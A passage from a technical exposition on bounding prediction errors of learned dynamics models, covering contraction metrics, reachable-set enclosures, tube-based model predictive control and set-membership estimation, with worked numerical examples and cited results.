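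To turn the estimate into a guarantee, Wang bounds how much one step of the learned model can stretch a small difference, using a measure of length that may vary from state to state. The bound on the exponent for learned models was 1.17 to 1.26 times the true value on a simple chaotic map that stretches space evenly, and about three times the true value on the Hénon map, which stretches space unevenly. On more complicated chaotic systems, the method gave no useful guarantee. The calculation also assumes errors are very small and takes ε as given, so it can't replace a bound on the one-step error.

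Wang tested 84 public models from TD-MPC2, a family of models for controlling simulated robots. The calculation gave no horizon for half of them, because their errors didn't grow exponentially. Of the other 42, only 11 had a calculated horizon within a factor of 1.5 of the measured one. In 25 of the 42, typical predictions crossed the error threshold within three steps, before exponential growth had time to matter.

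The same thing happened with V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model from Meta with an image encoder of about a billion parameters. Its exponent implied about 9 usable steps at an error threshold of 0.2. On 40 recordings of a real robot, the median error was already 0.63 after one step and grew slowly to 0.77 after eight. The exponent describes only how fast small errors grow, so a slow-growing error can still be too large from the start.

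Wang also compared the calculation with two statistical methods on a 40-variable chaotic system. Both predicted the usable horizon slightly better, but measuring the disagreement between four separately trained models takes four times the training, and computing a conformal bound requires data from the real system, in this case ten trajectories.

### How loose the bounds are

A common objection to Lipschitz bounds is that real errors are usually far smaller. *On Training in Imagination* measured this gap in May 2026 for a bound on a controller's total reward. The bound held in all 525 test configurations, but its median value was about 29 times the real error on 375 linear control problems and 286 times on 150 synthetic ones. The gap is likely to be wider in practice, because these tests used exact Lipschitz constants and the actual one-step errors, neither of which is available for a typical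 robot.

If a bound on distance were loose by the same factors at L = 1.1, the provable horizon would be up to 35 or 59 steps shorter, a large reduction for a system whose bound lasts only 25 steps.

Part of the gap arises because the bound multiplies the worst stretch of every step, although the steps may never all stretch in the same direction. In the linear system of Lambert and colleagues, with all eigenvalues at 0.5 and the other coefficients at their maximum of 1, one step can enlarge the largest coordinate of an error 2.5-fold. The Lipschitz bound therefore allows growth by a factor of 90 million over 20 steps, but multiplying the actual matrices shows that the error shrinks to less than a thousandth of its original size.

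Bounding the stretch over several steps at once can therefore remove much of the excess, but this is harder for a neural network than for a matrix. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) measures the stretch over 20 steps on sampled trajectories and uses its 95th percentile to monitor a model. It doesn't treat this figure as a certified constant, since the stretch along an unsampled trajectory may be larger. Training the model to be contracting is another way to lower the bound.

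Defenders of worst-case bounds reply that observed errors do not certify anything. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) takes a middle position. It says that the long predictions of learned models are not ready for critical uses because they are empirical rather than certified. But it notes that an older certified approach reached only tens of seconds, too short for most planning, and considers it better to work on certifying the longer predictions than to settle for such short ones.

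Test results can support a probabilistic claim. If 1,000 independent runs produce no violation, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 0.3 per cent under the same conditions. But the results can't support a claim about every possible run, or about a planner that starts choosing actions the tests never included. For such claims, a loose bound with justified assumptions is more useful than a small observed error, provided that the bound still excludes the unsafe states.

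## Using contraction to stop errors from growing

Errors stay bounded if the dynamics pull nearby states together. A Lipschitz constant below 1 guarantees this for discrete steps. But Liu and colleagues pointed out that for continuous motion, the Lipschitz constant of the velocity rule doesn't determine whether errors shrink or grow.

The Lipschitz constant is 1 for both x′ = x and x′ = −x, so the standard bound lets an error grow by a factor of e⁵, about 148, in five time units. The error does grow that much for x′ = x, but for x′ = −x it shrinks to 0.7 per cent of its initial size.

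### A growth rate with a sign

The *logarithmic norm*, also known as the matrix measure, can tell these two systems apart. Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced it independently in 1958. Over a short time h, the linear system x′ = Ax multiplies the state by about I + hA, where I is the identity matrix. The logarithmic norm measures how fast the largest stretch of this matrix departs from 1:

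μ(A) = the limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero

μ is −1 for x′ = −x, where the stretch is 1 − h, and +1 for x′ = x. *Modeling collective behaviors* (2018) explains that the resulting bound is tighter than one based on an ordinary matrix norm because μ distinguishes forward from reverse time.

For Euclidean distance, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The proof is short. If δ is the difference between two trajectories, then δ′ = Aδ, and its squared length changes at the rate

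δᵀ(A + Aᵀ)δ ≤ 2μ(A)·|δ|²

The distance after time t is therefore at most e^(μt) times the initial distance.

In a nonlinear system, A is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of how strongly each velocity depends on each state variable, and it varies from state to state. If μ(A) is at most c at every state on the line between the two trajectories, the distance between them after time t is at most e^(ct) times the initial distance. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) notes that c can be positive or negative, so the method also works for systems whose trajectories move apart.

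The result depends on how one measures distance. Moore's rotating system has μ = 0 in Euclidean distance, which correctly implies no growth. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, μ is 1, and the bound after one revolution is e^(2π), or about 535, the same limit that the upright boxes approached as the time steps got shorter.

### Contraction in a metric

A system that seems to expand in Euclidean distance may contract under a better measure. A *metric* M(x) is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues that gives a small displacement δ at state x the length √(δᵀM(x)δ). Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses the standard condition for contraction at rate λ:

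Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM ≤ 0

Here Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along a trajectory, and "≤ 0" means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue.

For a linear system with a constant M, Ṁ is zero, so the squared length V = δᵀMδ changes at the rate δᵀ(AᵀM + MA)δ, which is at most −2λV. V therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and the length √V at least as fast as e^(−λt). In the nonlinear case, the same calculation applies to every infinitesimal piece of a path between two states, and adding up the pieces bounds the length of the whole path. The whole path, not just its two ends, has to stay in the region where the inequality holds.

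If the eigenvalues of M lie between a and b, the Euclidean distance is at most √(b/a)·e^(−λt) times its initial value. The factor √(b/a) measures how stretched the metric is. Euclidean distance may grow by up to this factor before it shrinks.

The bound on the steady error follows from a balance of two rates. Let r be the distance in the metric between a disturbed and an undisturbed trajectory, and suppose the disturbance changes the velocity by at most D. The disturbance can lengthen r at a rate of at most √b·D, while contraction shortens it at a rate of at least λr:

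r′ ≤ −λr + √b·D

The two rates balance at r = √b·D/λ. Since Euclidean distance is at most r/√a, the steady error is at most

√(b/a)·D/λ

This formula doesn't depend on the horizon, and is the continuous-time counterpart of the limit ε/(1 − L) for discrete steps. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, treat a learned controller's error as a disturbance of this kind, which gives a bound on the steady tracking error proportional to the learning error.

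### An example in two dimensions

Preciado's main test system has the rates

x₁′ = −x₁ and x₂′ = −x₂ + x₁²

The system's Euclidean logarithmic norm is −1 + |x₁|, so nearby states can separate wherever |x₁| exceeds 1. For example, the states (2, 0) and (1.9, 0) start 0.1 apart. Their distance rises to 0.111 after about half a time unit, then falls to 0.0027 after five time units.

A change of coordinates explains why. Let z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ + x₁². Then

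z₂′ = −x₂ + x₁² + 2x₁·(−x₁) = −x₂ − x₁² = −z₂

and z₁′ = −z₁, so every distance in the new coordinates shrinks at rate 1. Measuring distance in z is the same as using a metric M(x) with the rows (1 + 4x₁², 2x₁) and (2x₁, 1).

A simpler, constant metric also works when both variables lie between −2 and 2. It weights squared differences in x₁ twelve times as heavily as those in x₂. The table uses the steady error formula, with a disturbance of 0.01, to compare both metrics with one that Preciado's program learned.

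| Metric | Rate λ | Stretch √(b/a) | Steady error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the new coordinates | 1 | 17.9 | 0.18 |
| Constant weights of 12 and 1 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.087 |
| Learned | 0.40 | 7.7 | 0.19 |

The metric with the fastest rate doesn't give the smallest error bound, because it is also the most stretched. A designer who needs a narrow enclosure should therefore optimise the ratio of stretch to rate. All three bounds apply only while the trajectories and the path between them stay in the square, and a trajectory that starts at (2, 2) leaves it immediately.

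### Enclosing reachable sets with balls

Contraction leads to a simple way of computing enclosures, which *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) sets out in three steps:

1. Simulate one trajectory from the centre of the starting set.
2. Bound the logarithmic norm in a region around it.
3. Grow or shrink a ball around the trajectory at that rate, with an allowance for disturbances.

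If the bound is c, the radius r follows r′ = c·r + D. With D = 0.1 and an initial radius of 1, the radius after ten time units is 0.205 for c = −0.5 and 178 for c = 0.5.

The ball can be an ellipsoid or a slanted box, depending on the norm. Earlier programs kept the norm fixed over each segment of the trajectory, then enclosed the old ball in a new one, which made the enclosure larger than necessary at every change. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*, instead let the shape change smoothly and repeatedly adjust how it changes to make the final set small. On a robot arm with four state variables, the enclosure reached the ten-unit horizon after five rounds of adjustment, and 20 rounds took 7.5 s. The Van der Pol oscillator needed 1,500 rounds and 23.8 s for a horizon of seven units. The optimised enclosure was wider early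 on so that it could be narrower at the end. Every round gives a sound enclosure up to the time it reaches, so a user can stop whenever the result is good enough.

*Lagrangian reachability* bounds the stretch over a whole time step instead of the instantaneous rate of stretching. In *Lagrangian Reachability*, Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2017) first enclose the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state, for every start in the current ball. They use this to compute the largest possible stretch, changing the metric if that makes the stretch smaller, and then multiply the ball's radius by the result. They compared the method with a version restricted to Euclidean distance and with CAPD, an established library for validated integration. The table gives the final volume of the enclosure divided by its initial volume.

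| System (state variables) | Horizon | Changing metric | Euclidean only | CAPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (4) | 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | failed | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Heart cell (2) | 4 | 0.006 | 4.0 | 0.29 |
| Biological model (7) | 4 | 71 | failed | 4,300 |
| Lorenz system (3) | 2 | 160,000 | 10²² | 45,000 |

The Euclidean version either failed or produced growing bounds on all four systems, so most of the benefit came from the choice of metric. On the chaotic Lorenz system, even the changing metric couldn't stop the bounds from growing, and CAPD did better. It was also about ten times faster. The program also overestimates the stretch when the starting set is large.

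### Controllers that make a system contract

Feedback can make a system contract even if it wouldn't by itself. Ian Manchester and Jean-Jacques Slotine introduced the *control contraction metric*, a metric in which some feedback can shrink the distance to any trajectory the system can follow. Planners can use the resulting error bound as the width of a tube around a planned path.

The standard version has a practical drawback. At every moment, the controller has to search for the shortest path in the metric between the current state and the target state, then add up small corrections along it. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, avoid the search by training a neural network π together with the metric. To follow a planned state x* with a planned input u*, the controller applies

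u = π(x) − π(x*) + u*

which takes two evaluations of the network. This works only if the control inputs act in directions that leave the metric unchanged. When those directions are constant, it is enough that the metric doesn't vary with the variables that the inputs change directly.

Their program checks contraction over whole regions during training. It encloses every entry of the contraction matrix in an interval and looks for the worst matrix within those intervals. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, checking every combination of interval endpoints would require testing more than 10³⁰ matrices, but a theorem by Jiří Rohn reduces the number to 1,024. The order of the arithmetic also matters because of the dependency problem. In a one-variable example, the usual formula gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which doesn't prove contraction, while an equivalent formula gives −5 to 0, which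 does.

Training and certifying the quadrotor took 644 s on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The certified region includes tilts of up to 22.5° about two axes. But the certified contraction rate is only 0.1, and the metric's eigenvalues may range from 1 to 50, so the steady error can be as large as 71 times the disturbance. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave for future work both limits on the control inputs and a proof that the quadrotor stays in the certified region. Some simulated flights left the region but later returned and followed the planned path.

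### Learned models that cannot expand

A developer can also limit how much a learned model expands distances. *Spectral normalisation* scales down each layer's weight matrix so that the most it can stretch any vector stays below a chosen limit. With standard activation functions, which have slopes of at most 1, the product of these limits bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The true constant is often smaller than the product, so the restriction can be tighter than necessary.

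How much accuracy a model loses by being forced to contract depends on the real system. Suppose one step multiplies a state between −1 and 1 by 1.1, but the model's Lipschitz constant may not exceed 0.95. The real outcomes span a range of 2.2 and the model's outcomes at most 1.9, so the model must be wrong by at least 0.15 at one end, however much data it has. With that one-step error, the long-run bound ε/(1 − L) is 3, which is wider than the whole range of states. The predictions no longer spread, but only because the model leaves out the system's real growth, which becomes model error instead.

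Requiring a learned model to contract can make it less accurate even when the real system contracts, if the requirement uses the wrong metric. In the linear system of Lambert and colleagues, a single step can enlarge an error 2.5-fold even though errors shrink in the long run. A network limited to a stretch factor of 1 in the same norm couldn't reproduce that step. Some developers therefore learn a change of coordinates along with the dynamics and require contraction only in the new coordinates.

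*Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) describes a similar condition for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next. A network with weights W contracts in a constant metric M when the symmetric part of MWD − M has only negative eigenvalues for every possible D, where D is the diagonal matrix of the activation functions' slopes. Any two copies of a contracting network that receive the same inputs converge to the same state, so the effect of the starting state fades exponentially fast. The network therefore can't model a switch that stays on or off indefinitely.

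### Systems that do not contract

For the same reason, a system with several stable resting points cannot be globally contracting. The system x′ = x − x³ has two, at −1 and 1. Trajectories that start at these points stay there, so the distance between them cannot shrink in any metric.

Contraction can still hold near each resting point. In this example the logarithmic norm is 1 − 3x², which is at most −0.92 for every x above 0.8. At x = 0.8 the velocity is 0.288 towards the resting point at 1, so a disturbance smaller than that can't push the state below 0.8. A proof can therefore use another method to show that the state gets above 0.8, and use contraction from then on.

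No change of metric can make a chaotic system contracting on the set where its chaotic motion takes place. Nearby trajectories there separate exponentially on average, and changing the metric alters distances by a factor of at most √(b/a), which exponential growth eventually exceeds. Individual directions or regions may still contract, but an error in an expanding direction will keep growing until the size of the set limits it.

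### Checking a learned metric

Even when a system contracts, it can be difficult to find a metric that proves it. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics* uses sum-of-squares programming to search for one for polynomial systems. This method proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Tsukamoto and colleagues warn that the size of the problem grows exponentially with the number of variables and basis functions. Neural networks can represent more general metrics, but a low training loss shows only that the contraction inequality holds, or nearly holds, at the sampled states.

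Preciado's program tests the inequality at points on a grid. It uses a Lipschitz bound to determine how large the margin at each point must be for the inequality to hold between points too. With about 4 million grid points, it certified polynomial metrics for the two-variable example in 19 of 20 training runs. Neural metrics needed 64 million points, and the program certified 13 of 20. Only one of those 13 would have passed on the smaller grid, so a failed check is often due more to a coarse grid than to a flaw in the metric. Preciado estimates that a polynomial metric would need about 250,000 points with two variables but 4 × 10¹⁷ with six.

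Splitting the region only where the check is inconclusive is much faster. For three of the polynomial metrics, this took between 0.04 and 0.12 s, compared with about 3 s on the grid. It was less successful on a model of two connected power generators. When both state variables lay within 0.25 of the resting point, the program certified all 20 runs. At 0.5 it certified none, and using eight times as many boxes raised this to two. At 0.75 it certified none with either number of boxes. These failures don't prove that no suitable metric exists. On the smallest region, a constant matrix with no learning also worked, so it makes sense to try one first.

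A certificate for a learned model also has to carry over to the real system. Let η be the margin by which the contraction inequality holds for the model, and μ₁ a bound on how fast the metric varies between states. If the model's velocities are wrong by at most δ₀ and its Jacobian by at most δ₁, Preciado proves that the real system contracts in the same metric when

η > μ₁·δ₀ + 2b·δ₁

Even a small error in the predicted velocities can therefore turn contraction into expansion if it varies rapidly from state to state.

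Preciado tested the condition by fitting a model to 300 noiseless trajectory samples. The average fitting error was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the data contained a systematic error from estimating velocities as differences between nearby positions. The certified bounds on the model's true errors were about 0.0005 for both the velocities and the Jacobian. Together, these bounds used 95 per cent of the margin, and the Jacobian bound accounted for most of that. Preciado could compute the bounds only because the true equations were known. For a real robot, an engineer would need independent limits on how sharply its dynamics can vary.

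## Planning with feedback through tubes and receding horizons

Feedback can stop errors from growing in a system that would otherwise amplify them, but a worst-case prediction narrows only if it includes that feedback.

### Fixed inputs and policies

An *open-loop* prediction fixes all future inputs in advance, while a *closed-loop* prediction fixes a *policy*, a rule that computes each input from the state at that time.

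Suppose a state x changes according to

x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

where u is the controller's input and w is a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction. With fixed inputs, each step multiplies the deviation from the plan by 1.2 and adds up to 0.1. The largest possible deviation is 0.1 after one step, 0.22 after two and about 18.7 after 20.

Now suppose the controller adds −0.7 times the current deviation to the planned input. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The largest possible deviation is 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and it never exceeds 0.2.

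The corrections can be as large as 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the planner has to reserve that much of the input range in each direction. If the actuator can deliver inputs from −0.4 to 0.4, the plan can use only −0.26 to 0.26. The table shows the same calculation for other gains.

| Gain on the deviation | Factor per step | Limit on the deviation | Input to reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2 | no limit | 0 |
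| −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

A weak gain needs a larger reserve than a moderate one because it lets deviations build up. The gain of −1.2 cancels each deviation in one step and is the best choice here, but strong gains amplify measurement errors, which this example leaves out.

Many controllers get feedback by planning repeatedly. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control (MPC), a program plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first, measures the new state and plans again. The system therefore reacts to disturbances even if each plan is a fixed list of inputs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this method as a way of embedding feedback in open-loop optimisation.

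But the predictions inside each plan don't include these reactions. If x has to stay between −2 and 2, no fixed sequence of nine or more inputs is provably safe, whatever the starting state, although a controller with a gain of −0.7 could keep x near zero indefinitely. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such open-loop predictions unrealistically conservative, because feedback will counteract the noise in the real environment.

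### Optimising over policies

In *Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems*, Scokaert and Mayne (1998) include future feedback in the optimisation by searching for the policy with the lowest cost under the worst disturbances.

*Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2004) gives an example in which the next state is x + u + w, the disturbance w can be as large as 1 in either direction, and the state must lie between −1 and 1 after two steps. No fixed pair of inputs can guarantee this, because the two disturbances can add up to 2 in either direction, but the policy u = −x can, because it cancels the first disturbance before the second arrives.

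A policy has to specify an input for every possible state, so the program can't list all the options. For a linear system with convex costs and limits, it is enough to consider disturbances at their extreme values. The program computes a separate input sequence for each sequence of extreme disturbances. A *causality constraint* requires the inputs for two disturbance sequences to be identical for as long as the disturbances are, because a controller can't react to a disturbance that hasn't happened yet.

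The result is a tree that branches at every step. If the disturbance has v extreme values, a plan of N steps needs

1 + v + v² + … + vᴺ⁻¹ = (vᴺ − 1)/(v − 1)

separate inputs. With two extreme values, this is 3 inputs for two steps and about a million for 20. If 12 state variables each have their own disturbance, there are 4,096 extreme combinations, and a plan of only three steps needs 16.8 million inputs.

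Kerrigan and Maciejowski therefore consider the approach questionable for long horizons. For short horizons, a program can compute the whole policy in advance. With two state variables and a two-step horizon, their computation took just under 23 s and divided the states into 71 regions, each with a simple linear rule.

### Tube-based control step by step

*Tube-based control* avoids the tree by choosing the feedback rule beforehand and planning only the path. A well-known version is by Mayne, Seron and Raković, in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005). In the first example, with limits of ±2 on the state and ±0.4 on the input, it works as follows:

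1. Choose a gain that makes deviations shrink, such as −0.7.
2. Find a *robust invariant* error set, which a deviation can never leave once inside it, whatever the disturbance. Here it is the range from −0.2 to 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2.
3. Tighten the limits by the size of this set and of the corrections. The planned state must stay within ±1.8 and the planned input within ±0.26.
4. Measure the real state x and plan a *nominal* path, one without disturbances, within the tightened limits. The program may start the path at any point z within 0.2 of x. The path must end in a *terminal set*, from which a known controller can keep the nominal state within the tightened limits for ever.
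5. Apply the first planned input plus the correction −0.7·(x − z), then return to step 4.

The tube is the sequence of error sets around the nominal path. In this example, a 20-step plan has 21 unknowns, the 20 inputs and the starting point, instead of the min–max plan's roughly one million inputs.

Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, choose the error set by optimisation to keep the tube narrow. They test this on a system with two state variables, limits of 1.85 and 2 on the state, and disturbances of up to 0.5 on each variable. The optimised tube still takes up half the distance from the target to each state limit, and the corrections use 37 per cent of the input range. If the disturbances were twice as large, this tube would leave no room for the nominal path.

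### Why replanning alone guarantees nothing

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 40 m to stop. A planner that looks only one second ahead can keep the speed constant until the wall is 20 m away, since every one-second plan ends before the wall. But once the car is less than 40 m away at that speed, a collision is unavoidable. Faster replanning doesn't help, because each plan still looks only one second ahead.

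The same can happen in the numerical example. From a nominal state of 1.4, the full planned input of −0.26 keeps the path below 1.8 for eight steps but not for nine. Without a terminal set, a planner with a five-step horizon would accept this state.

A planner is *recursively feasible* if having a valid plan now guarantees that it will have one at every later step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls this persistent feasibility. The terminal set makes it possible to prove that a planner has this property.

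In the example, the terminal set can be the range from −1.3 to 1.3. At its edge, the nominal state naturally grows by 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26 per step, which is the most the planned input can cancel. The terminal controller −0.2·z therefore holds the nominal state where it is.

Suppose the program has a valid plan with states z₀ to z_N and inputs v₀ to v_(N−1). After the first step, it can construct another valid plan from the old one:

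1. The real state is now within 0.2 of z₁, because the error set is invariant. The new path can therefore start at z₁.
2. The new plan reuses the old inputs from v₁ onwards. These lead through the same states up to z_N, which already satisfy the tightened limits.
3. The old path ended in the terminal set, so the new plan adds one input from the terminal controller. This keeps the path in the terminal set and within the limits.

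The same argument applies at every later step, so a single valid plan at the start guarantees safety indefinitely. The controller can switch to a better plan whenever the solver finds one, and can use the shifted old plan if the solver doesn't finish in time. Raković and Mayne also prove that the cost of the best plan falls at each step by at least the cost of the step just taken, so the nominal state approaches the target.

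The proof covers unlimited time, however short the horizon is. A longer horizon gives the system more time to reach the terminal set, so the planner can accept more starting states. Raković and Mayne use a horizon of 21 steps, which lets the system start at −8.5 in a variable whose error set extends only 1 in each direction.

The guarantee still depends on the disturbance bound and the model. A gust that exceeds the bound can push the real state out of the tube, and there may then be no valid new plan. For nonlinear mobile robots, *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses the same argument and requires the tube around the shifted plan to lie inside the old tube. The argument assumes a feedback controller can keep the robot's tracking error within a known bound.

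The proof can also make a planner more cautious than necessary. *Once upon a time step* (2023) points out that classical tube methods require the predicted path to be safe under all disturbances over the entire horizon. It proposes ensuring feasibility directly for the next step instead.

### Policies that react to past disturbances

A fixed tube has the same width at every step. In the example, it reserves 0.2 from the start, although a system that starts exactly on its path can be off by at most 0.1 after one step. The same gain also has to work everywhere, close to an obstacle or far from one.

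Optimising the gains along with the path is difficult because their effects multiply. If the gains at steps 1 and 2 are K₁ and K₂, the effect of the first disturbance on the state at step 3 is

(1.2 + K₁)·(1.2 + K₂)

Such products make the optimisation nonconvex, which means that a solver can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best.

A *disturbance-affine* policy avoids the products. After each step, the controller can calculate what the disturbance was by comparing the measured state with the prediction. It then adds a planned multiple of each past disturbance to the input. If the multiples for the first disturbance are M₁ and M₂, its effect at step 3 is

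1.44 + 1.2·M₁ + M₂

This is linear in the unknowns, so the program can optimise the path and the reactions together. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes the two problems as equivalent for a linear system with a known model, although the disturbance version has more variables.

The number of reactions grows with the square of the horizon. A 20-step plan has 190 pairs of a past disturbance and a later input. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables and four inputs, each pair needs a matrix of 48 numbers, so the plan needs 9,120 numbers in total. A 100-step plan needs about 238,000. *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (2023) presents a method whose number of variables grows only in proportion to the horizon. The method also makes recursive feasibility easier to obtain, but it measures the remaining cost with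 a quadratic function, which adds some conservatism.

### Tubes for nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, a wider tube also increases the error that it has to cover. Suppose the linearised model in the example is wrong by up to μ·r² when the deviation is at most r. The tube then has to satisfy

r = 0.5·r + μ·r² + 0.1

The radius is 0.2 at μ = 0, 0.28 at μ = 0.5, and 0.4 at μ = 0.625. For larger μ, the equation has no solution, so under the bound this gain can't keep the error within any constant tube.

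*Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2025) uses an error bound of this kind. Its program jointly optimises the path, the reactions to disturbances and the tube's radius at each step, so it can avoid paths where the linearised model is poor.

Recursive feasibility is harder to prove here because the linearised model depends on the nominal path. Moving the start of the path changes all the matrices that follow, so the old reactions may no longer work. Leeman and colleagues keep the old path and add a second path that corrects for the difference between the old path and the measured state. The shifted plan then remains valid if the terminal set is suitable.

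They ran the full method on a pole balanced on a cart, with a ten-step horizon, and the tube stayed within the limits. However, they estimated the curvature bound from samples, so it may be too small, and their general-purpose solver was extremely slow.

A simplified planner for a simulated rocket landing with 17 state variables left out the curvature term, the terminal constraints and the correcting path. Each planning step took about 20 ms of the 50 ms available. The rocket landed upright and stayed within all its limits, whereas a planner that only penalised violations broke several safety limits and oscillated. But the recursive feasibility theorem doesn't cover these runs, because the simplified planner lacks the parts the proof depends on.

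Graphics processors have since made much longer horizons practical. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) compares its solver with FastSLS, which Leeman and colleagues used for the rocket.

| Horizon | FastSLS | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 ms | 9 ms |
| 100 steps | 630 ms | 27 ms |
| 1,000 steps | 189 s | 0.8 s |

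In a hardware test, a four-legged robot with 61 state variables used the method to cross an obstacle field without a collision, replanning 50 times a second. However, the method doesn't formally account for the linearisation error. Fang and Chou say it could, but the tubes would be wider. Its record of no safety violations is therefore an experimental result, and for nonlinear robots the computed tube isn't guaranteed to contain the robot's actual trajectory.

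### Disturbances that depend on the state

*Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) describes the usual practice of using one worst-case bound for a model error that varies from state to state. Such a bound can be very conservative.

Suppose the error in the first example is at most 0.02 + 0.04·|x|. Over states up to 2, its largest value is 0.1, so a planner with a single bound needs the same tube radius of 0.2 everywhere. Around a path that stays at zero, a planner that uses the full formula has to satisfy

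r = 0.5·r + 0.04·r + 0.02

and the radius is only 0.043. This works only if the error grows more slowly with the deviation than feedback can shrink it. If the coefficient were 0.5 or more instead of 0.04, no finite tube would exist.

Some errors also come from a constant that the controller can learn, such as the robot's mass or a steady wind. Most adaptive planners update their estimate after each measurement but use the current uncertainty throughout the next plan. In *Planning to Learn*, Srinivasan, Panse and Chou (2026) account for the reduction in uncertainty that future measurements are guaranteed to provide. The planner can't know the future estimates, but it can calculate how uncertain they will be, because that uncertainty depends on the planned path and the disturbance bounds, not on the measured values.

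They tested the method on a simulated car with two unknown constants over 70 steps. When the constants acted in the same way as the controls, so that the controller could cancel them directly, the tube had 18 per cent of the volume of one planned without learning. When they didn't, it had 53 per cent. The next table gives the results for the second case, with volumes relative to the planner that covers linearisation errors but doesn't learn. In the worst-case runs, the disturbances stayed at fixed extremes and the true constants were at a corner of their allowed range.

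| Learning in the plan | Linearisation error covered | Typical tube volume | Steps inside the tube, worst-case runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 100% | 100% |
| yes | yes | 53% | 100% |
| no | no | 71% | 97.8% |
| yes | no | 11% | 97.8% |

The narrowest tube is therefore unsound. In a second test with two obstacles, the tube from Srinivasan and colleagues' method had about 6 per cent of the volume of one based on a contraction metric, and the simulated car stayed inside both. A third method produced a larger tube than Srinivasan and colleagues' method did, but the car was inside it at only 95.5 per cent of the steps in the worst-case runs because the method left out the linearisation error.

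The planner can also choose a path that makes learning easier. In a simulated quadrotor flight, disturbances were weaker at higher altitudes. When the cost function rewarded accurate measurements, the planner climbed before flying to its goal. The detour reduced the typical tube volume by about 97 per cent and the tracking error from 2.5 cm to 0.9 cm. All 200 test flights stayed inside their tubes.

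The method was also fast enough for replanning. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the median planning time was 5.5 ms, within the 50 ms available per step. The medians for two rival methods were 188 ms and 887 ms. Srinivasan and colleagues explain how adding a terminal set could give recursive feasibility.

### Tubes around learned models

When the model comes from data, the gain and the terminal set must work for every system consistent with the data. *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2026) represents the possible linear models as a polytope and requires one gain to stabilise all of them. The terminal set must be large enough to contain the remaining deviations, yet fit inside the tightened limits. Scarce or noisy data enlarge the polytope, so a suitable gain or terminal set may not exist.

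Another option is to accept a small probability of failure. The planner in *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) samples possible models and chooses a terminal set that is invariant for all of them. The real system may differ from every sample, so recursive feasibility holds only with a chosen confidence. A more cautious terminal set makes the guarantee deterministic, but the planner can then handle fewer starting states.

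Feedback can even make long guarantees possible for chaotic systems. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) proves recursive feasibility for a controller that uses a model identified from data and switches on after 150 s. If the controller has a valid plan then, it will have one at every later step, as long as the model error stays within its assumed bound. The actuator, which is limited to 1,100, must also be able to supply the input the controller needs. If the paper's bound on that input exceeds the limit, an engineer has to check separately that the actuator never reaches the limit.

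## Shrinking the set with measurements

The controllers in the tube examples receive the exact state at every step. Real sensors make errors and often measure only some of the variables. *Set-membership estimation* therefore computes the set of all states consistent with the model and the readings so far. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) traces the method to papers by Schweppe in 1968 and by Bertsekas and Rhodes in 1971.

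### Predict, measure and intersect

A program that estimates the state in this way repeats four steps:

1. It propagates the current set through the dynamics and adds the disturbance, as in any reachability calculation.
2. It takes a reading y and forms the set of all states that could have produced it. If the sensor's error is at most σ, the measured quantity must lie between y − σ and y + σ.
3. It intersects the two sets.
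4. It encloses the result in a shape that it can store.

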